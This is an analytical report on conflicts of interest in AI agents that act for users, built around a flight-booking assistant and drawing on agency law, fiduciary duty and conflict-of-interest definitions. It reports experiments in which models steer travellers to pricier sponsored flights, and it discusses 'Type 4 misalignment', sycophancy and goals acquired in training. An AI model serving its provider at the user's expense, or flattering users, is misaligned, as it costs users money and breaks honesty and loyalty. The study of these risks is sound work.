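# Conflicts of interest in AI systems that act for others

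## Agents, beneficiaries and the objectives given to AI systems

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions as well as producing text. It can search websites, fill in forms, order goods and pay for them. Many agents run on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge quantities of text and then connect to tools such as a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) opens with Operator, an agent released in January 2025 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser much as a person would, and could order groceries, reserve a restaurant table or book a flight.

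Air travel has since become a common testing ground. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes how an agent built by Booked AI found a seat on a major international airline, then paid for and ticketed it once the customer had confirmed the flight and fare. Actual use is still small. According to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*, 70% of consumers are interested in using AI agents to plan travel, but traffic from language models accounts for less than 1% of room nights at Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com.

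Every AI agent that acts for someone works towards an objective, which is either a goal written into its instructions or a quantity its makers trained it to increase. That objective can differ from what is good for the user, who may have no way of noticing.

### The parties to a booking

Lawyers and economists already have settled terms for acting on another person's behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software cannot consent. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) add that software cannot face the financial and criminal penalties that keep human agents in line, and they warn against treating software and human agents as equivalent.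 This report therefore uses "agent" more broadly to mean anyone or anything that acts for another with some freedom to choose how.

The principal is the party that gives the agent its task and authority. The beneficiary is the person whose good the agent ought to serve. They are often the same person, and Lange (2026) notes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that legal writers use either word for the party whose interests are at stake. But they can easily be different, as when a company's travel desk books a seat for an employee. AI systems also involve a provider, the company behind the system. Sometimes the provider is two companies, a developer that trains the model and a deployer that offers it to the public under its own name.

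Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on a booking website for a flight to Lisbon. Two flights would suit her equally well, with the same times, baggage allowance and number of stops, but one costs 200 euros and the other 380. The airline selling the 380-euro ticket pays the website's owner a 10% commission, or 38 euros, and the other airline pays nothing. The traveller is both principal and beneficiary, the assistant is the agent and the website's owner is the provider. If the assistant recommends the 380-euro flight and she buys it, she pays 180 euros more so that the provider can gain 38.

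These figures are invented, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on much the same situation. The researchers had language models act as a travel assistant on a flight-booking website, where sponsored flights were nearly twice the price of the alternative. In some trials, they told the models that the website would earn a commission of 1, 10 or 20%. They wrote the traveller's utility from a ticket as V − c/w, where V is the value of the trip to her, c the price and w her total wealth, and the company's as B + rc, where B is its ordinary profit on the sale and r the commission rate. In the Lisbon case, V is the same for both flights. If B is too, the provider earns 38 euros more from the more expensive flight, whoever the customer is. The traveller's loss is 180/w, which is a hundred times as large for someone with 1,000 euros as for someone with 100,000.

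The provider would prefer to sell the more expensive ticket even if both airlines paid the same rate. At 10%, it would earn 20 euros on one ticket and 38 on the other. Such fees are common outside travel. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the example of shopping websites that charge sellers a share of the item's price, and so profit more when customers buy a higher-priced version of the same product.

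### Why people delegate, and why their instructions are incomplete

People delegate a task because someone else knows more about it or because they have better uses for their time. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) stress expertise, arguing that it would be wasteful for everyone to train as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser each time they needed one. Delegating a flight booking mostly saves time. Prices and seats can change from minute to minute, and *Last to board* in The Business Times notes that cancellation rules often come as plain text in no standard format, which makes offers slow to compare.

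But a traveller who delegates to avoid comparing fares also gives up the comparison that would have exposed a bad choice. She sees a 380-euro flight that fits her plans, and she never learns of the other flight unless she repeats the search herself.

Better instructions would not fully protect her either. Suppose she asked for a flight on Friday morning for less than 400 euros. Both flights meet that description. She did not tell the assistant to take the cheaper of two equivalent flights, because any competent person would take that for granted. She also said nothing about overnight layovers, an airport two hours from the city, or an airline about to go bankrupt, and she could not list every such condition.

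Under the law of agency, an agent has implied authority to do what he reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells her agent to send a document overnight, spend no more than $100 and make sure that it arrives by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the agent doubts that the postal service will deliver on time, he may reasonably pay the $95, although nobody told him that he could weigh reliability against price. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may have to cover the extra $50 himself.

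Software handles such gaps unevenly. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. A reporter for The Business Times told Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel company Ixigo, that she wanted to attend the first two days of a named conference in Mumbai, stay near the venue and spend no more than 50,000 rupees. She did not give the dates, which anyone could have looked up, and Tara offered her flights a week too early. In both cases the software badly filled a gap in the instructions, and there is no sign of a commercial motive.

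Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Contracts between people are nearly always incomplete, because foreseeing every contingency, bargaining over it and checking compliance would cost more than the deal is worth. According to Benthall and Shekman, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield drew the connection to AI. Like someone drafting a contract, an engineer who designs a reward, the numerical score that a system learns to increase, has to state in advance what she wants, and she will leave things out. If the score counts completed bookings but not price, the 200-euro flight and the 380-euro flight earn the same score.

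When two people sign an incomplete contract, the missing terms are supplied by custom, professional habit and, in the last resort, a judge who decides what the parties would have agreed had they thought of it. But an AI system has this background only to the extent that its makers have managed to build it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that keeping such systems in line with people's intentions will depend on a larger legal framework that brings a community's norms into the relationship between principal and agent. In the meantime, the assistant fills the gap by choosing a flight according to the objectives already built into it.

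### Where an objective enters the system

The traveller's request only partly determines what the assistant does. The assistant's objectives also come from the model's training, the deployer's instructions, and the measure the provider uses to decide which version of the product to keep.

Training is the first stage at which an AI system is given objectives. A language model initially learns only to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in documents like those it is trained on. Developers then adjust it, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Next, people judge samples of the model's output, and the developer uses their judgements to train a second program to predict how a person would rate an answer. That program scores large numbers of new answers, and the training procedure changes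 the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers use another AI model in place of the human judges.

This process increases predicted approval, which is a proxy objective, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the beneficiary's welfare. The two can differ, since a rater may well approve of a clear and courteous recommendation without knowing that a cheaper flight existed. The developer controls the training signal because it chooses the examples and the judges. Lange observes that users have no access to a developer's training data or evaluation procedures, so they cannot check for themselves whether the system works in their interest.

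A deployer that builds a booking site on another company's model can steer the model without retraining it. The deployer writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that its software sends to the model along with the customer's message. Riedl and Desai describe this as standard practice. Most of what goes into these prompts is harmless, such as the assistant's name, its tone and how to deal with a complaint, but the deployer can also include commercial preferences. Wu and colleagues used one prompt that included the words "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". They worded it as a suggestion rather than an order so that the outcome would also depend on the model's own tendencies. Because a model's training and its deployer's instructions both affect what it recommends, an outsider could not easily tell which was responsible for a single bad recommendation.

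The traveller ordinarily sees her question and the reply, but not the system prompt, which may also take priority over her wishes. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Specification, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contained a "chain of command". As Riedl and Desai summarise it, a model should follow the deploying platform's instructions before the developer's, and the developer's before the user's. There are sound reasons for some such order, since a bank would not want customers to talk its assistant out of its security rules. But the same order also places an instruction to prefer sponsoring airlines above the traveller's request for a cheap flight.

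Deployers make other choices that customers do not see. A Business Times reporter learned of one only by asking Ixigo's co-founder, Rajnish Kumar. He told her that Tara got the conference dates wrong because the company had limited the assistant to certain sources, such as Google's database of places and some travel-related searches. He defended the limits as a way to keep the software predictable, which is a reasonable aim.

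The business measure is the least visible of the three, because nobody has to write it into the assistant. Companies often choose between versions of a product with an A/B test, in which they show each version to a different group of customers and keep the one that does better on some measure. For travel websites, that measure is typically conversion, the share of visitors who book. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, points out that conversion does not show whether a version serves the customer. A version that persuades people to book an unsuitable, high-commission trip can raise conversion as much as one that finds them a better match.

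In the Lisbon example, suppose version A tends to recommend the 200-euro ticket and version B the 380-euro one, and that 10 in every 100 visitors book with either version. A manager who looks only at conversion has no reason to prefer one version. A manager who looks at commission income keeps B, because every 100 visitors bring in 380 euros under B (ten sales at 38 euros each) and nothing under A. She may never read a conversation or know why B earns more. If the company keeps choosing versions this way, the assistant will increasingly recommend more expensive flights, although no one told it to.

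The provider picks the measure, and customers see neither the measure nor the results. Liu claims that no platform publishes a figure for how well its assistant's recommendations serve travellers, so even a company's own compliance officer may be unable to tell her board whether the product steers people. This is one academic's account from outside the industry, in a preprint, and companies may well have unpublished figures. Measures other than sales can raise the same problem. Lange is concerned with assistants that people use for months at a time, which may be shaped by engagement, retention or reported satisfaction.

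How much of this one company controls depends on who supplies the agent. PYMNTS reports that United Airlines is blocking unauthorised third-party agents from booking its flights, and that Airbnb will begin to introduce its own travel agent in the first half of 2027. When a customer uses a seller's own agent, the seller can set the agent's instructions and measures of success. An outside agent may also have a conflict of interest, because its provider has to earn money somehow.

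The customer's approval before payment gives only partial protection. In the booking that The Paypers describes, Mastercard's system checked the payment against the flight and amount the customer had approved, and would have stopped it if they had not matched. This check protects a traveller from paying for something she never agreed to, but it would not have helped the traveller to Lisbon, who approved the 380-euro ticket because she did not know about the other one.

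### Fiduciaries, and the questions that follow

The law has long dealt with people who hold power over others' affairs under instructions that cannot cover everything. A fiduciary is someone whom the law obliges to use entrusted power for another's benefit, such as a trustee, company director, lawyer or doctor. Benthall and Shekman trace the idea back as far as the Code of Hammurabi. A fiduciary owes a duty of loyalty, which forbids her to put her own or a third party's interest before the beneficiary's, and a duty of care, which requires her to act with competence and adequate information. A human travel agent under both duties would breach the duty of care if he missed the 200-euro flight through a careless search, and the duty of loyalty if he found it but kept quiet to earn the commission. It is unsettled whether these duties bind the companies behind AI systems.

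The traveller loses 180 euros whether the cause is carelessness or a commission, and her receipt looks the same. The remedies differ, because a better search tool would fix the carelessness but do nothing about the commission. Lawyers and ethicists reserve the term "conflict of interest" for situations in which a secondary interest risks swaying judgement owed to someone else, and not every faulty recommendation arises that way. This raises the questions of when a divergence between an AI system's objective and its beneficiary's good amounts to a conflict of interest, how such a conflict causes harm, and what restrains it.

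## What makes a divergence a conflict of interest

The term "conflict of interest" is fairly recent. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date its first use in a court case, in roughly its present sense, to 1949, and report that no ordinary English dictionary seems to have listed it before 1971. They surveyed the ethical codes of American lawyers, accountants, architects and engineers. None of the four professions defines the term, but their codes describe situations that members must avoid or manage. The accountants' code does not use the phrase and refers instead to threats to "independence" and "objectivity". All four professions want to protect their members' judgement from outside influence.

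### The standard definitions

According to Michael Davis, a philosopher who has written on the subject since the early 1980s, a person has a conflict of interest if he is in a relationship that requires him to exercise judgement for someone else and has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. Davis uses "judgement" to mean more than following a rule. For example, two competent travel agents may weigh a long layover against a lower fare and disagree without either being wrong. Emailing a customer the ticket she has already bought takes no judgement, so a commission can't create a conflict of interest in that task.

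Many later definitions use the vocabulary of the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), written for a medical journal, he distinguished a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as financial gain. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*).

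A committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on Thompson's work in 2009 but changed his wording. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, it defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. Because the definition requires only a risk, nobody has to show that the secondary interest influenced a particular decision. The committee also added "actions" to "judgement", which suits software that makes bookings and payments as well as giving advice.

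In the Lisbon example, the primary interest is the traveller's interest in a suitable flight at a good price. The secondary interest is the provider's 38-euro commission. The conflict is the risk that the commission will affect which flight the assistant recommends.

A primary interest has to be one that somebody has undertaken to put first. Doctors agree to put their patients' welfare first when they act as doctors. A shopkeeper makes no such commitment, and his customers know that he would like to charge them more. Buyers and sellers have opposed interests in every market, so the term "conflict of interest" would lose its use if it covered all of them. An airline's website that lists only the airline's own fares therefore has no conflict of interest in this sense. An assistant that offers to find a traveller the best flight differs because it invites her to rely on its choice. Lawyers dispute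 whether such an invitation creates a legal duty, but it is a plausible basis for an ethical one.

Secondary interests are usually legitimate. The committee's examples include money, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee does not claim that it corrupts people more than ambition does. A secondary interest becomes objectionable when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision. Even a small one can do this, since research on doctors suggests that small gifts can influence them without their noticing. A provider's stake can also look small when one considers only a single sale. If 100,000 customers a year bought the more expensive ticket, a commission of 38 euros on each ticket would bring in 3.8 million euros.

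### Why a conflict needs neither harm nor a bad motive

The US government's Office of Research Integrity, which deals with research misconduct, says in its guidance *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* that a conflict lies in the situation and not in anyone's behaviour. People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money sway them, which may be true, but they can still have a conflict. The office adds that a conflict is not intrinsically bad.

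The Institute of Medicine committee gives practical reasons for looking at the situation. Outsiders can rarely establish why a doctor or researcher made a decision, and seriously trying to find out would be slow and intrusive. Patients usually lack the knowledge to judge the decision itself, experts may be able to judge it only after the damage has occurred, and many decisions are close calls with good reasons on each side. The two Lisbon flights are unusually easy to compare because they differ only in price. If the 380-euro flight left an hour later and had a better punctuality record, the assistant could defend either choice, and nobody could tell from the recommendation whether it had made that choice because of the commission.

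A conflict of interest makes judgement less reliable, but the error can go in either direction, and even the person making the decision may not know which. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineer whose university asks her to sit on a committee that awards research money, although she is applying for some of it herself. She might judge rival proposals too harshly without noticing, or try so hard to be fair that she judges them too leniently. Davis concludes, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve." Similarly, a provider afraid of bad publicity might instruct its booking assistant to avoid sponsoring airlines, and a traveller would then miss a sponsored flight when it was the best one.

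It is less settled whether having a conflict is itself wrong. Lange argues that a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not it causes harm. In his example, a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds. But Davis and Johnston report that lawyers regard conflicts as a normal part of practice. Lawyers blame a colleague for taking a client without properly dealing with the conflict, not for being in a position where one could arise. Lange's trustee acted on her conflict by investing the money, so his example supports the narrower claim that acting under an unmanaged conflict is wrong even when the result is good. A provider that merely receives an offer of commission has done nothing wrong yet, but it can be blamed once it lets a conflicted assistant advise customers without any safeguard.

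Some official definitions divide conflicts by how far they have developed. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, written for public employees in the Australian state of Victoria, distinguishes actual, potential and perceived conflicts. The Institute of Medicine committee rejects the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts because it suggests that a conflict isn't real until someone favours the secondary interest. By then, the committee argues, the person has committed a different kind of offence, such as malpractice or taking a kickback. The committee's approach is more useful for AI systems because it lets a customer or regulator identify the conflict from the commission agreement, before anyone has overpaid.

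This is not too strict, because conflicts vary in severity and don't all call for the same response. The committee judges severity by how likely undue influence is and how serious the harm would be. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, when the relationship is long and close, and when the decision-maker has wide discretion. The harm is more serious when something important is at stake, when the decision affects many people, and when nobody holds the decision-maker to account. An overpriced ticket matters less than a wrong prescription, but a booking assistant has wide discretion and may serve thousands of people a day, and hardly anyone outside the company reviews its recommendations.

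### Error, bias, divided duties and misalignment

A bad recommendation is often just a mistake. Davis separates failures of competence from failures of independence. An engineer fails in competence when she lacks knowledge that her profession expects of her, and in independence when she is competent but subject to "pressures, loyalties, commitments, or the like" that make her less likely to do the job properly. Tara, the travel assistant, made the first kind of error when it got the conference dates wrong. An incompetent assistant's errors don't consistently favour its provider, and some cost the provider money, but a commission gives the provider a reason not to correct the errors that benefit it.

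Unlike random error, bias has a consistent direction, but it does not always come from an interest. Suppose an assistant tends to recommend large airlines because its training documents mention them more often. Small airlines lose business and some travellers overpay. If the provider earns the same whichever airline travellers choose, this is a bias without a conflict of interest. If the large airlines began paying the provider for bookings, the bias would become part of a conflict of interest, because the provider would have a reason to keep it.

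A conflict of duties arises when an agent owes loyalty to two parties whose interests clash. The National Academies give the example of a doctor whose patient wants a contagious disease kept secret, although someone else is at risk of infection. The doctor gains nothing either way, and neither confidentiality nor protecting the other person is clearly secondary. But lawyers call it a conflict of interest when one lawyer represents both sides of a case, and the Victorian Public Sector Commission classes a conflict of duty as a type of conflict of interest. The distinction is still useful because a provider can end its conflict of interest by refusing the commission payment, but an assistant booking for a couple who want different flights cannot solve the problem by abandoning its duty to one of them.

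Misalignment, the broadest of these ideas, is the term researchers use for any case in which an AI system's behaviour departs from what people want or value. Riedl and Desai warn that loyalty is not a synonym for alignment. They describe a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds one at $425 but buys another at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with the seller. They call this the agentic loyalty problem, and distinguish it from an "errant tool" that exceeds the user's wishes and a "bad tool" that helps a malicious user do harm. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An agent could complete the $450 purchase efficiently, describe the item accurately and offend nobody, so Riedl and Desai argue that developers need to build loyalty into those criteria.

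According to Lange, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) say that alignment involves four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society) and that we have to examine the relationship between each pair. A system can be well aligned in one relationship and badly aligned in another. For example, an agent that runs a disinformation campaign exactly as its user asked serves the user at society's expense. Gabriel and Keeling use the term "Type 4 misalignment" for cases in which an AI system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. They observe that the usual ways of framing the alignment problem have tended to leave these cases out.

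This kind of misalignment is close to a conflict of interest, but the two can occur separately. Gabriel and Keeling's category covers systems that actually serve the developer at the user's expense, whereas a conflict of interest requires only an undue risk that they will. The airline's commission creates that risk when the provider signs the agreement, but the Type 4 misalignment begins only when the assistant starts to recommend worse flights because of the commission.

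### Which measures create a conflict

A company that operates an AI assistant needs to measure how well the assistant works. Lange sorts the possible measures by how they relate to the user's interests.

Feedback that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict of interest, because loyalty requires the developer to optimise for that benefit. For example, a booking site might reward its assistant when the price of a ticket it sells matches the cheapest equivalent fare available at the time.

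Satisfaction scores are an imperfect proxy for users' interests. Lange treats relying on them as a question of competence, which falls under the duty of care. A developer that takes the Lisbon traveller's five stars as proof of good service has been careless, since the traveller never learned of the cheaper flight. According to Lange, this carelessness can turn into disloyalty if the developer knows the scores are misleading but leaves the flaw in place because fixing it would reduce engagement.

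Lange calls engagement measures tied to retention or revenue "the conflict proper". They connect the developer's decisions about the assistant to the developer's own interests. Commission income per visitor is one such measure.

In practice the boundaries are less clear. The fare comparison measures price but not comfort or reliability, so even the best available measure is partly a proxy. A company may also optimise for satisfaction because satisfied customers come back. It therefore matters both which measure a company chooses and what it does when that measure diverges from its customers' interests.

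Lange also dates the conflict later than the Institute of Medicine committee would. He writes that it exists whenever engagement and user welfare diverge. If a language tutor's users return more often when they are learning more, then on Lange's wording there is no conflict yet. On the committee's definition there may already be one, because the company would have a reason to keep users practising after they had stopped making progress. The committee's view is preferable here because it allows for safeguards before engagement and welfare diverge.

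Lange's most important observation is that these conflicts are hard to remove. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but in commercial AI assistants, he argues, the engagement measure is also the target of optimisation, and current methods struggle to separate the two. For example, if a provider trains its booking assistant to raise commission income and then cancels its agreements with the airlines, the payments stop, but the assistant may keep recommending the more expensive flights until someone retrains it. This applies only where the provider has used such a measure in training. If it has only written a preference for sponsors into the system prompt, it can delete that instruction.

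### Whose conflict it is

So far the secondary interest has belonged to the provider, and one could argue that it always must. The assistant cannot spend 38 euros, and it is no better off when the traveller buys the more expensive ticket. Riedl and Desai point out that nobody can fine or imprison it either. An entity that cannot gain or lose seems to have no interest that could interfere with its judgement. On this view, the provider's conflict reaches the customer through the assistant, as it would through a biased brochure.

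Lange holds that whoever exercises the relevant control owes the duties. A developer that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and companies that share control also share the duties. A booking site that earns commission and writes the system prompt therefore cannot shift the responsibility to the company that trained the model. Correcting the assistant's output does not end the conflict, because the provider still controls the system, has the same commercial interest, and will make its next decision under the same pressure.

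Another argument for the provider-only view is that software exercises no judgement that an interest could distort. Ethicists have often contrasted judgement with decisions that follow something like an algorithm, and on a strict reading this excludes software, which runs on algorithms. The argument is too weak to support the view, because although a language model calculates its answers mechanically, no programmer wrote a rule for choosing between the two Lisbon flights. The traveller has delegated to the model the same open-ended choice she would have left to a human travel agent, and she is just as exposed to whatever influences that choice.

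The main objection to the provider-only view rests on the broad meaning that some definitions give to interests. The Office of Research Integrity counts any "commitment, goal, or value" held by an individual or institution as an interest, and financial gain is just one example. Suppose a model acquires a stable goal during training, such as winning approval, and pursues it under different instructions and for different companies. Nobody intended this, and no provider earns anything from it. If the assistant tells a traveller that her plan is excellent when it will make her miss a connection, the goal has displaced her interest much as a commission might have. Under a definition limited to the provider's gain, the assistant would still count as independent.

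The objection shows that a goal can act as a secondary interest even when no one profits, but not that the software has a conflict of interest in the full sense. If every persistent goal counted, nearly every misaligned system would have a conflict of interest, and the term would no longer distinguish a sponsored assistant from a badly trained one. Several remedies would also not apply. A court can order a provider to hand over its commission, but a model that seeks approval has no profit to surrender, and it may be unable to report its own goals reliably. Limits on what an agent may do without permission would protect a user whether the assistant is sponsored or badly trained.

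It is therefore clearer to attribute the conflict of interest to the provider and to treat a goal the system acquired in training as a separate source of the same risk. A provider that discovers such a goal and has a commercial reason to leave it in place also becomes answerable for it. How often present systems have stable goals of this kind is an empirical question.

### Three cases

The definition should cover cases where a commission has no visible effect. In the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, most of the models tested often recommended sponsored flights, but Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning never recommended them to well-off users. A real booking site that used this model and had the same arrangement with airlines would still have a conflict of interest, because the provider would still profit from the more expensive ticket and could change the model or its instructions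 at any time.

The result does bear on how severe the conflict is. The Institute of Medicine committee refused to rely on individual decisions partly because human motives are hard to establish. Software is easier to examine in one respect, since a researcher can repeat the same request many times, with and without a commission, and compare the answers. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. Even a result of zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. It also applies only to the model and wording tested, and an ordinary customer cannot run such a test on her own assistant. A good test record is evidence that the conflict is well controlled, but it does not remove the conflict.

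A proxy can cause a lot of harm without any clear conflict of interest, as a well-known case from health care shows. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm scored patients by their predicted medical costs. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than their illnesses warranted and fewer of them qualified for help.

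Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has medical bills of $9,000 a year and the other has bills of $5,000 because she has trouble reaching a doctor. A system that ranks patients by predicted cost would put the second patient lower, although she may need the extra help more. This error need not benefit anyone. Costs are related to illness and recorded in a convenient form, so a team that seemed careful could choose cost as the measure in good faith. That choice would be a failure of care rather than a conflict of interest. It would be a conflict of interest if whoever chose the measure stood to gain from it. An insurer, for instance, has its own reasons to be more interested in expensive patients than in sick ones. The algorithm's output would look the same in either case, so identifying a conflict requires knowing who chose the measure and what they stood to gain.

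The remaining case is a provider that learns its proxy is harmful and keeps it. Suppose a booking site asks customers to rate the assistant right after they pay. Its analysts find that customers who gave high ratings often regret their choice after the trip, and they propose asking for ratings then. The managers refuse because the new ratings would lead the assistant to recommend fewer expensive packages. On Lange's account, this failure of care has become a failure of loyalty.

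The managers' reason matters. If they had kept the old ratings because too few people answer surveys after a trip, they might have been mistaken about the best measure without being disloyal. Lange allows companies to consider costs and make a profit, but he objects when they act on commercial factors in a way that simply trades the user's interests for their own. This brings back the problem of motive, because managers can nearly always find a technical reason to leave a profitable flaw in place.

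Under the Institute of Medicine committee's approach, the conflict existed as soon as the company stood to profit from misleading ratings, whatever its managers were thinking. Their decision to keep the flaw after discovering it is evidence that they then acted disloyally. An outside reviewer can establish that the company profited from the flaw, and when it learned of it, without having to determine anyone's motives. Refusing to investigate would not excuse the company either, because under the duty of care as Lange describes it, a fiduciary who could obtain relevant knowledge and fails to do so is already in breach.

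The table sets out the main sources of conflict for AI agents, using the flight-booking assistant as the example.

| Source | What competes with the beneficiary's welfare | Example | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | The provider's income from commissions, advertising or retention | The provider earns 38 euros if the traveller buys the more expensive ticket | A conflict of interest on the provider's part |
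| Training signal | A proxy such as approval, or a goal the system acquired while learning to increase it | The assistant praises a poor itinerary because people rate praise highly | A failure of care, combined with a conflict of interest if the provider profits from the flaw |
| Several beneficiaries | The welfare of another person whom the agent also serves | An employer wants the cheapest fare and its employee wants the shortest journey | A conflict of duties |

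## Whose welfare counts and how it is judged

The two Lisbon flights are easy to compare, but most choices are less clear. A traveller might pay extra for a later flight because she hates early mornings, while a frugal friend would call it a waste of money. Nobody can say that an assistant's objective differs from her welfare without a standard for what her welfare is.

Four standards are in common use: what the user asks for, what satisfies her now, what she would want if she were informed, and what is in her best interests.

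### Four standards

Agency law starts with the principal's instructions. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to comply with all the principal's lawful instructions. Benthall and Shekman call this the obedience model of loyalty. The best argument for it is that people usually know their own lives better than anyone who serves them, and an assistant that sticks to the request leaves little room for its provider's opinions. *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Consumer Reports' account of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford, describes loyalty in much the same way. In its example, a man asks for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget, and a loyal agent compares models on the criteria he gave. But people also give orders by mistake. Benthall and Shekman mention email providers that keep deleted messages for a short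 time in case the user did not mean to delete them, whereas strict obedience would mean destroying them at once.

A satisfaction standard lets the user judge the result as well as the instruction. She may be unable to say in advance what makes a hotel pleasant, but she knows afterwards whether she slept well. Her rating is also easy to collect. But she can only rate what she knows about, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its employees. In two of the four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, with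 averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Satisfaction scores can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

Informed preference deals with both problems. The Lisbon traveller may be content with her 380-euro ticket, but she would have chosen the other one had she seen it. Her values also count under this standard, since a traveller who knows both prices may still pay more to avoid an airline she dislikes. However, a gambler can know the odds, want to place another bet, and wish the next morning that someone had stopped him. It is also unclear whether everyone has a settled informed preference. Benthall and Shekman cite research in which people judged the same decision differently depending on whether researchers described it as a chance of gain or a risk of loss.

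Even when such a preference exists, the assistant has to guess it. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each had a five-minute chat with Claude about their taste in books and separately ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with those of the people they represented on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about those people.

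A best-interests standard would protect the gambler. According to Benthall and Shekman, the legal scholars Richards and Hartzog prefer it for digital platforms because consumers cannot understand how such complex systems work, so their instructions are a poor guide to their interests. The law can sometimes make the standard precise. Under the prudent investor rule, a trustee serves beneficiaries by following modern portfolio theory, which in practice means seeking the best return for the risk taken. The trustee need not investigate what else would make them happy. If a beneficiary wanted the trust to sell its shares in certain companies for political reasons, the trustee would not necessarily have to do so. The beneficiary could end up richer while her money supported something she abhors.

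### Why behaviour does not reveal welfare

Companies often avoid choosing among these standards by watching what users do. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this assumption can mislead even a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who ate them may want more, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

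Their model describes a user who goes through a stream of items, such as videos, and has two sets of preferences. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. "System 2" looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. After each item, system 2 still wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, the item holds system 1's interest and the user moves on to the next one without making a decision, so she can leave only when system 1 has lost interest. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v on average, and watching it means giving up another use of her time worth W.

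A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 remains interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. It then gains nothing more, but system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. If she visits at all, the totals are:

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away and both totals are zero.

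Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no impulsive viewing (p = 0), she watches five items and gains 5. The platform then changes its selection, and her visits double to ten items. If the new videos hold her considered interest for longer, so that q is 0.9, her benefit also doubles to 10. But if they are only harder to stop watching, so that p is 5/6, she watches the five she wanted and five more that she did not, and her benefit is zero. The platform records ten items in both cases, so an A/B test that compares the length of visits could not distinguish them.

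Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest visits leaves the user with zero benefit. As long as she gains anything, she keeps coming, and a slightly higher p lengthens her visits, so a platform seeking longer visits has a reason to keep raising p until the benefit is gone. If p rises any further, she abandons the platform. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

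Gripping content is not always bad for people. If better videos are also harder to stop watching, v and p rise together. If v = 2 + 0.8p in the same example, the user's benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls. A rule against anything compulsive would prevent that improvement.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical and describes media feeds, whereas a booking assistant that someone uses twice a year offers fewer occasions for impulse. It also relies on a disputed philosophical position, that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Someone who spends an evening on silly videos and regrets it the next morning could object that their preferences that evening count too. Even if we reject that position, people who are doing well and people who are doing badly can still behave identically.

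### Paternalism

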